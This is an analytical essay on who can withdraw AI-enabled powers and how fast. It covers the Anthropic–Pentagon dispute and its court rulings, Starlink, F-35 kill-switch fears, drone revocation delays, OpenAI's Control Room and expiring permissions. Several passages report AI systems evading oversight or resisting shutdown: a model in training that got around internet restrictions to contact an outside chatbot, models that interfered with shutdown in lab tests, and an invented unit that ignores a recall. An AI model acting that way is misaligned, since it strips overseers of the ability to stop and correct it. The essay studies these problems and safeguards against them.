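The operator can usually withdraw the power fastest. A police chief who learns that her drones are misidentifying people can ground them that afternoon without asking anyone. But the operator also wanted the power in the first place, and stopping may mean admitting a mistake. Australia's Department of Human Services could have stopped averaging people's income to calculate welfare debts at any time, yet it continued while the welfare tribunal repeatedly cancelled the resulting debts.

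An elected government can overrule the operator, as San Francisco's supervisors did when they blocked police from using robots to kill, but it can't reverse a software update that it doesn't know about.

Courts are more independent than either, but they have to wait for someone to sue. That is usually a person the AI system has already harmed, and nobody can sue over a use of force they don't know about. Judges also hesitate to overrule an army during a war.

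A vendor can limit a machine's use through the contract or the product's design, or by refusing to supply the next version. The vendor may know about weaknesses that the operator has never seen. But nobody elected it, and it has commercial interests. If the vendor is foreign, another country's government may also be able to influence the decision.

### Anthropic's contract and the two refused uses

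American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). National security users had their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's terms were looser than the public's and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

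In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon wanted a rule change that would permit new uses of a model it already had. Anthropic was therefore not withdrawing a power it had granted. The new term would have removed a contractual obstacle to connecting Claude to weapons, but would not have connected it to any.

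Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Better models could resolve the first objection, but the second would remain until legislators changed the law.

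Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, gave the court a more worrying account. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. This would have made the bans more flexible, but part of a military operation would have depended on reaching a company executive by phone. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

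Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to another software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

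### The supply-chain-risk designations

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company's products from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to keep and too important to lose.

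Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He then signed formal designations, dated 3 March, under two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

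Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The Pentagon first justified the designation partly by saying that Anthropic might interfere with a model already in use. Michael told Judge Lin's court on 17 March that the company was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

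According to the evidence before Judge Lin, Anthropic could not do what Michael had feared. Once it had handed over a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, it could not access, alter or shut down that model, or see what military users typed. The model also did not change by itself. To provide a different version, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving it. Claude Gov contained a tool that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.

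Much of this comes from a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, so it is the company's own account. But the government had a strong reason to rebut that account and didn't. The government also abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic could still influence how the military used Claude by training a model, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

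The ban on lethal autonomous warfare, by contrast, was purely a contract term for the Pentagon, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. If an officer had connected Claude to an armed drone in breach of the contract, Anthropic would not have seen it happen. Unless Claude refused, the drone could have attacked, and Anthropic could only have complained or sued afterwards. Unlike a contract term, a trained refusal might make a weapon fail in the middle of a battle.

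### Two courts and two statutes

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two statutes have similar definitions that differ in a few important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
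| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the statute and regulations require. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

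RedState reports that the D.C. Circuit thought the two rulings could coexist because the statutes differ. The definitions do differ, but the courts also disagreed on points that statutory wording can't explain. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin also thought the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, but the D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice afterwards was enough. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the formal section 4713 determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

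The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's judgment still blocks the government-wide ban and the order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

The two courts partly agree. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor, so Anthropic's victory in that court gave it no right to keep selling to the Pentagon on its own terms. Neither court ordered the company to drop its two limits. The lawsuits were about whether the government, besides ending the contract, could also keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence work.

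### What "manipulate" means

The definition in section 4713 is a list that begins with sabotage and malicious acts and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the last phrase must therefore refer to something equally hostile. On that reading, a company doesn't manipulate anything by telling its customer what its product will refuse to do.

The majority disagreed, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. Katsas called this a certainty and not just a risk, while accepting that the company's intentions were noble.

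Henderson thought the majority had read the word far too broadly and that Congress was worried about deceptive or subversive interference. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements show which threats it had in mind.

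The wording of the 2018 law supports the majority's reading. Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate", although the older law already contained the narrower words "adversary" and "subvert". But the majority's reading is too broad. Every company that trains an AI model affects what the model will refuse, and the leading models all refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If that counts as manipulation, the definition no longer separates risky suppliers from safe ones. The main remaining limit is that the secretary must find an exclusion necessary and milder measures unavailable, and the court deferred to him on both.

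Unpredictability doesn't separate them either. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear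 the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

As Anthropic's negotiations collapsed in late February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had won the guarantees that Anthropic couldn't get. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Altman said the company would limit unmanned killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints, without writing them into the contract. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

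Amodei was Altman's competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgement isn't neutral. OpenAI's arrangement could be stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because a constraint built into the product can stop a prohibited use, while a contract term only gives the vendor grounds for complaint. But a vendor can loosen its own constraints without asking anyone, and the Pentagon could press it to do so. It's unclear what would happen if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful order, since Hegseth had required every AI contract to allow any lawful use.

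The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes OpenAI's position less secure than it looks. A model trained to refuse certain military tasks would fit the majority's definition of manipulation at least as well as Claude does, so OpenAI would depend on the Pentagon to tolerate its limits.

### NSPM-11's rule for vendors

NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's weapons policy, also addresses the fear Michael raised in March. It requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a mission-critical AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

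This is a sensible rule for a system that soldiers' lives depend on. On the evidence before Judge Lin, Claude's deployment on the Pentagon's systems already met it, because Anthropic couldn't alter the model once it was deployed. The rule matters more for software that a vendor runs on its own servers and can update at will. Such a vendor would have to give up its ability to make changes alone, or let the government approve them first.

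The rule does not require vendors to accept every use. A contract term that prohibits autonomous weapons does not disable or modify anything, and a company can still decline to sell the next version. It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals trained into a model. If the government knows about a refusal and accepts the model anyway, it has arguably approved the refusal, but the rule would forbid a vendor from adding a new refusal to a replacement model without telling the government.

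Under this rule, a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault can't correct it immediately. It must first persuade officials to accept the fix or suspend the software, and they may be reluctant during a campaign. The rule would work better if officials also had to answer a vendor's warnings within a fixed time.

### The case for government control

The best argument for leaving the decision to the government is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a weapon's funding, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

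This argument holds even for someone who distrusts the present government and trusts Anthropic. The power that lets a careful company block autonomous weapons would let another company block the defence of an ally to protect its own factories in the attacking country. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such limits "reverse regulation", because a private firm is setting rules for the state. Companies can also abandon their limits. Skydio's chief executive, for example, disowned part of the company's no-weapons pledge.

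The military also needs equipment that works. A ship's crew might use a model to sort incoming drones by the danger they pose, only for the model to refuse because it classifies the task as autonomous targeting. The crew may not have time to rephrase the request. Katsas acknowledged both this danger and the risk that an unconstrained model might invent targets, and concluded that the president and the defense secretary must weigh them. An analysis on Lawfare, a legal website, argued that the designation was unlawful but accepted that there were some real concerns about Claude's reliability.

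### The case for letting vendors set limits

A vendor's strongest argument for limiting how its product is used is that it knows how the product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from doubts about how the military runs operations. An air force would listen to an aircraft maker that said a wing had never been tested above a certain load. The maker would normally let the air force decide what to do, though, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban. Still, a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use in which it expects the product to kill the wrong people.

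The second argument is that "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where few laws apply. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could change what the contract allowed by rewriting its own policy, without going back to the vendor. Courts are also a weak check. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it didn't want judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

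Technology companies supported Anthropic, and former military service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on its side. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage debate among the people who best understand the technology.

A vendor is still poorly placed to protect the public interest. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Another company can usually take over the work, and Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors to choose from. One company's refusal may therefore only delay a use of AI.

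The two sides' best arguments apply at different times. A vendor's knowledge is most useful before deployment, when the vendor can explain what it has not tested and the army can still buy something else. The army most needs reliability once troops depend on the system. It would be reasonable to let vendors refuse a use in writing at the start, but not to let them withdraw a working system during an operation. Amodei's offer to help move the Pentagon to another supplier was consistent with this. Legislators should decide whether the state should have autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at all, and a contract is a poor substitute for their decision.

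### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022

Ukraine's army relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, after Russia invaded in February 2022. Later that year, Ukraine sent explosive boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats needed Starlink for their control signal.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, originally reported that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack. Isaacson soon corrected this. Coverage had not been active, and Musk had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Musk said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

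In a separate and more serious allegation, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying any errors. Musk's refusal to extend coverage is well established because he confirmed it himself, but the evidence for the reported shutdown comes from anonymous sources.

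The refusal affected the boats the same way a shutdown would have. The difference still matters, because an army can plan for losing coverage during an advance only if it knows beforehand. SpaceX also had far more power through Starlink than Anthropic had over Claude, because a satellite network needs its owner to keep running it, while customers can run a copy of an AI model on their own computers without the developer.

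### The F-35 in Europe, 2025

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. Politicians and commentators in several European countries that own or have ordered the American F-35 fighter jet began to ask whether Washington could disable the aircraft remotely with a "kill switch".

Nobody produced evidence that one existed. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied it, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. These denials don't completely settle the question, because they came from organisations with an interest in the programme and outsiders can't inspect all of the software.

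Most foreign owners of the jets do depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If it stopped supplying them, the jets would still take off the next day, but over the following months fewer would be fit to fly, and those still flying would be worse at recognising new threats. An American president could therefore withdraw much of an ally's air power without a kill switch, and the ally's own parliament and courts could do little about it.

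## Whether the power can be withdrawn in practice

A police chief may have the authority to disarm her drones but be unable to do so before they fire again. Her order has to reach every machine, every machine has to carry it out, and her officers have to manage without the weapon afterwards. The Senate committee's draft would require that operators be able to end an autonomous weapon's attack, and a vendor may have a contractual right to withdraw its software, but a jammer can still block the radio signal needed to do either.

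### How many shots fit into the delay

Suppose 500 armed drones are in the air and each can fire once every two minutes, or 250 shots a minute in total. If a halt order takes 35 seconds to work, they can fire about 146 more shots. If 50 of them are out of radio contact for another 20 minutes, those 50 can fire ten more times each, which adds 500 shots. A tenth of the fleet would then account for more than three-quarters of the shots fired after the order.

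These figures are upper limits, because most drones would have nobody to shoot at most of the time. But people usually order a halt because something has gone wrong, and a fault that made the software falsely detect guns everywhere would bring the actual number closer to the limit.

OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. This figure is for jobs in data centres, not for weapons. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how this works. Each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks the number with a central service before it generates anything. Once someone has stopped the job, the check fails and the model produces nothing more. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the delay arises because the system stores permissions for a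 short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

An off switch is among the easiest to build in a data centre, because the company controls the machines and the connections between them. An armed drone, however, often carries its own computer and can keep firing without outside approval unless its designers have made that approval a requirement.

The revocation delay is the time from the decision to withdraw a power until the last machine stops using it, so it also leaves out the time people take to decide. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's models in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run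 was expected to stop automatically but didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

At 250 shots a minute, the drones could fire 4,500 times in the first 18 minutes if they had enough ammunition. A faster off switch would have saved almost none of those 18 minutes. A police department would gain more by deciding in advance which alarms automatically ground the fleet, and by letting the officer on duty ground it without asking the chief.

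### When the radio link fails

A halt order can't reach a drone that has lost its signal, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it will stop, return or continue.

A ground robot is the simplest to stop, because it can stand still. A quadcopter can land, or hover until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so stopping it means bringing it down somewhere, perhaps on a road. In a war, the enemy may also capture a drone that lands with its explosives intact.

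Many consumer drones return to their launch point when they lose contact with their operator. This often brings them back within range of a halt order and lets the owner recover them. But they have to navigate back, usually with satellite signals that an enemy can also jam, and anyone who follows one back can find the operator.

A drone that continues its mission after losing contact is the most useful to an army and the hardest to call back. If a commander withdraws its permission to attack during that time, the order has no effect until contact resumes.

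Designers can also set separate rules for flying and firing. A police drone that lost its signal could keep filming, or fly home, with its Taser locked. This would be a small drawback for a city, because lost signals in police work mostly come from buildings and hills, and officers are usually on their way. It would be a much bigger problem for an army, because any enemy with a jammer could lock the weapon. In Ukraine, Russian units put their jammers beside the equipment they most want to protect, so a drone that held fire whenever it lost contact would fail against the most important targets.

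Jamming pushes armies towards drones that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. Once a drone can do this, jamming no longer protects its target, but it still blocks a commander's order to call off the attack.

An army can limit the damage by letting a drone that loses contact attack only a target that a person has already chosen. The first edition of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, in 2012, required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If each of the 50 drones out of contact had one chosen target, they could make at most 50 attacks instead of 500. Drones that explode on impact are also limited to one attack each, because the attack destroys them. The most worrying case is a reusable drone that finds its own targets.

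A commander can also set limits before launch. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe an imaginary rescue drone flying in mountains where its designers expect the link to drop. A chip inside the drone tests each manoeuvre against rules from the mission plan, with or without a signal. The plan also sets limits at which the drone's authority ends. For weapons, they suggest limits on area, time and type of target. If the commander changes her mind while the link is down, her new order takes effect only when it returns, so she has to choose the limits on the assumption that she can't change them later.

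### Whether dependence makes switching off too costly

The ability to halt every machine is no use if nobody dares to give the order. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that people could lose control of AI this way even if no machine rebels. Organisations that refuse to use AI fall behind rivals that do, so they adopt it. Once AI sets the pace of work, they need more AI to keep up. Their staff lose the skills to take the work back, and switching off becomes more disruptive each year. For a government, removing AI from the military would eventually mean leaving the country exposed to better-equipped enemies. Each step looks sensible at the time because it saves money or effort. The paper compares the result with a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption.

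This argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and the welfare systems in Australia and Michigan don't support it well. Both governments stopped automating the decisions and continued to pay benefits. Australia's Robodebt lasted for years mainly because officials wouldn't admit that the debts were unlawful, which can happen even when nobody needs the system.

OpenAI's response to the September incident is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. The company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, despite being in one of the most competitive industries in the world. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* notes that this was its second pause in three months. But this pause lasted only 11 days, and customers weren't yet relying on the models in training, so it was a much easier test than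 pausing ChatGPT for 11 days would be.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a better example of how hard it can be to withdraw an AI system once it is in use. The government was angry enough to call Anthropic a security risk, but it still allowed six months to phase out Claude, even though it was switching to another company's AI rather than giving up AI altogether.

The argument is strongest in war, where an enemy will exploit any weakness that switching off creates. It is weaker for police, who can ground their drones for a week without giving burglars a decisive advantage. The argument also assumes that people must keep or remove AI as a whole, but a police department that relied on drones to reach emergencies could remove their Tasers and keep their cameras. When a department adds force later, its officers still remember how they worked without it, so the power should be fairly easy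 to withdraw at first. Withdrawing it becomes harder as those officers retire, or if the city cuts the number of officers because the drones seem to replace them.

Officials deciding whether to switch off a fleet have to weigh the cost of stopping against the harm the fleet could do if its software has a fault. That potential harm increases as the fleet grows.

Officials can measure their dependence on a system by practising without it. If a department grounded its armed drones for one day a month and recorded how well officers coped, it would notice any decline before it became unable to manage without them. Organisations can also recover lost skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Such training takes time from other work every year, and a budget office will be tempted to cut it while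 nothing is going wrong.

### The off-switch game

Unlike a program that only tracks a truck in a video, an AI agent that makes plans to reach a goal might have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Colijn and Podar call this the "stop button problem". They imagine an autonomous military unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall after the situation has calmed down, because the recall conflicts with those orders. The example is invented, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how often.

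*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses a machine's incentives when a human can switch it off. The machine is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer. Deferring means proposing the action and leaving the human free to press the off switch.

Suppose the human knows U and always chooses correctly, allowing the action if U is positive and switching the machine off if U is negative. Deferring to her is then worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the probabilities the machine assigns to them. A machine that doesn't defer must choose between acting and switching itself off using only the average, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse, and it is better whenever the machine assigns some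 probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose a police drone estimates an 80% chance that a man is an armed attacker and a 20% chance that he is a bystander. Stopping an attacker is worth +10, and stopping a bystander is worth −30. If the drone acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it defers to an officer who lets it stop an attacker but not a bystander, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A drone whose only goal was the best outcome for people would therefore defer.

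Real officers make mistakes. If the officer chooses wrongly with probability e, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, or 8 − 14e. This falls below 2 when e exceeds about 43%, so the drone should still defer to anyone who is clearly better than a coin toss.

A more confident drone has less reason to defer. If it estimates a 95% chance that the man is an attacker, acting at once is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 11e, so deferring is worse once the officer errs more than about 14% of the time. If the drone is certain, any human error at all makes deferring worse. The drone's incentive to accept an off switch comes from doubt about its own judgement, so a drone that is confident and wrong has little incentive to accept one when people most need to stop it.

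The game also leaves out time. Deferring loses some of its value if the attacker might escape while the officer studies the picture. In the first example, where the officer makes no mistakes, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of that value before acting at once was equally good. A loss that large is unlikely on most police calls but quite possible when a missile is approaching.

A more basic assumption is that the machine has the same goal as the human and is only unsure what that goal is. Engineers don't know how to guarantee this. If they trained a drone to stop as many suspects as possible, every stop would count toward its score, so an officer's veto could only lower it.

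In laboratory experiments, some language models have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, sometimes despite an instruction to allow it. How often they do this varies greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt.

Engineers therefore have good reason to build an off switch that works without the machine's cooperation. OpenAI put its check in the software that runs the models, not in the code for each experiment. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company considered the experiments' code too scattered and changeable for a critical protection. Neither a bug in one experiment nor a model that ignores a request to stop can disable the check.

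### Permissions that expire

A weapon can be designed to lock unless it regularly receives a message from its operator allowing it to continue. The operator then doesn't have to rely on a message telling it to stop, because silence has the same effect.

The 50 drones out of contact show how much this can help. The table assumes that each drone received its last permission just before losing the signal and that it could otherwise fire every two minutes.

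| Limit on the 50 drones | Most shots in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| No limit | 500 |
| Four cartridges per drone | 200 |
| Permission lasts five minutes | About 125 |
| Permission lasts one minute | About 25 |

If a permission expires unless a signal renews it, an enemy can disable the weapon by jamming the signal until the permission runs out. A one-minute permission would suit a police Taser but would make a military drone useless near a jammer. An army might choose 20 minutes, long enough to complete an attack, but it would then have to accept anything the drone could do in that time. The drone also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who could set the clock back could make the permission last past its expiry.

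Permissions can also be set to expire after months or years. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digital certificate for each high-risk use of AI, with an expiry date and a public record of whether officials have suspended or revoked it. By default, the system would have to reach a minimum score on each of five measures, one of which covers how reliably people can override it or shut it down, so a drone with excellent aim would still fail if its off switch were unreliable. Saparning does not test the certificate on a real system, and a regulator would still have to decide how high the minimum scores should be.

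Long-term expiry, such as ending a permission after a year, would help with the reluctance that kept Robodebt running. The people who want the power would have to ask for it again, so nobody would need to admit a problem before it stopped. Expiry also adds paperwork, and a useful system may lapse because an office is late. It provides no check if officials renew every certificate without looking at the evidence.

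### Taking the weapon off

Unplugging a police drone's Taser and locking it away withdraws the power more reliably than any software could, because no hacker can reattach it remotely and the AI doesn't have to cooperate. The drone can still film, so the department keeps most of what it relies on the drone for.

Removal is also slow. Five technicians who each need ten minutes per drone would take almost 17 hours to get through 500 drones, not counting travel between docks, and they can work only on drones that have landed. Removal works as a second step, after a radio order has grounded the fleet. In a war it may be impossible, because soldiers would have to collect armed machines from places within range of enemy fire.

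A department can get part of the benefit by loading fewer cartridges before each flight. That limit holds even if the radio, the clock and the software all fail. But a drone with one cartridge can't try again if it misses an attacker.

### Separate hardware and false stop orders

Engineers can also put a small, independent circuit between the drone's main computer and its weapon. The circuit cuts power to the trigger unless it has a valid permission, regardless of the main computer's commands. Data centres are beginning to use something similar. According to Blycha and colleagues, the chip company NVIDIA has a design that monitors AI agents from separate hardware. NVIDIA states that if an agent tries to leave its permitted area, the design can isolate it within milliseconds.

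Extra hardware adds cost and weight, which matter more on some machines than on others. An army could easily afford it on a ground robot that will serve for ten years, but even a $20 circuit would be a noticeable expense across hundreds of thousands of cheap disposable drones. Owners would also find it harder to add the hardware to machines they already have than to order it on new ones, so a camera drone that somebody arms later is least likely to have it.

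Any stop command also gives an enemy something to attack. If Russian engineers learned how to send the stop command to Ukrainian drones, they could disarm a whole fleet during a battle. Cryptographic signatures can make the command very hard to forge, and giving each drone its own key would prevent an enemy who captured one from using its key to stop the others. Neither measure protects against an insider, or against an attacker who breaks into the headquarters that sends genuine orders.

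If a machine also stops when it loses contact with its operators, an enemy can stop it by blocking the signal, without forging a command. OpenAI accepted this risk. If a fault or an attack takes Control Room down, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service recovers. OpenAI loses hours of research to a false stop. A police department could usually accept one too, because officers can still respond to the call. But a false stop could be fatal for soldiers who depend on armed drones to hold a position.

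An army could let any unit stop its own drones immediately but require two officers in different places to approve stopping the whole fleet. An intruder would then need to compromise both to stop the fleet. Waiting for the second approval would also delay a genuine emergency order, and in the example of 500 drones, each extra minute allows up to 250 more shots.

### Legal revocation under AULA

Blycha and colleagues propose combining the legal and technical steps in an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A register would tie each AI system to a person or organisation that answers for it. Lawyers would write the system's contracts and orders alongside matching computer code. Before each important act, a separate program would check the act against that code and could allow it, refuse it or pass the question to a human.

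When someone withdraws an AI system's authority, AULA cancels the digital credential that proves that authority and every credential that depends on it. If one agent has given work to ten others, all ten lose their authority too. AULA also records when the authority legally ended and when the system stopped, so officials would know how long the delay was.

The plan works better for enforcement without force than for weapons. Suppose a tax agency's AI agent orders banks to freeze accounts, and the agency then withdraws that power. Under ordinary common law, an organisation can remain bound by its agent's dealings with someone who hasn't heard that the agent's authority has ended. Under AULA, the bank's computer would check the agent's credential and refuse the order. Even if news of the withdrawal hadn't reached the bank, the credential would soon expire. But a drone can fire a Taser without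 anyone else's agreement, so the cancellation works only if the drone's own hardware enforces it.

AULA would be expensive to set up. Governments would have to create registers and pass laws that recognise them, and lawyers would have to turn instructions into code, which is hard for rules like proportionality that depend on judgement. Blycha and colleagues concede that the system couldn't stop someone running an open-weight model on unregistered hardware. They leave a full treatment of weapons to a later paper and list testing among the work still to do.

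AULA's contracts can also give the other side notice and time to correct a breach before a revocation takes effect. This is reasonable for a purchasing agent that has overspent, because cancelling it immediately might cost more than the mistake. A city that used the same terms for armed drones would add days to a delay that its engineers were trying to cut to seconds. Its contract should let it lock the weapons first and hear the vendor's objections afterwards.

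## Security forces that do not refuse orders

Armed drones that obey every order, including the order to stop, could still be dangerous if the person commanding them wanted to stay in office after losing an election. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to help such a person. Several researchers argue that replacing soldiers and police with machines would remove this protection, even if the machines never malfunctioned.

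### The argument in four steps

1. Rulers depend on soldiers and police to stay in power.
2. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders that are unlawful or deeply unpopular.
3. Automated forces won't refuse orders unless somebody builds them to.
4. Automation therefore removes a check on whoever commands the forces.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and argues that this restrains governments in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to its forces, or to the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. People may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd or oppose the government, but a drone has no such reasons.

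Machines obey by default. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Today's AI models refuse some requests because companies trained them to, but a company can train a military version differently. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic wrote Claude's published constitution for its general-access models, so the public can't learn from it what a military model would refuse.

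Automation only prevents refusals by the people it replaces. If five supervisors of automated drones replace 1,000 pilots, any of the five can still refuse an order. But a ruler can find five loyal people much more easily than 1,000.

### Slow decline or sudden coup

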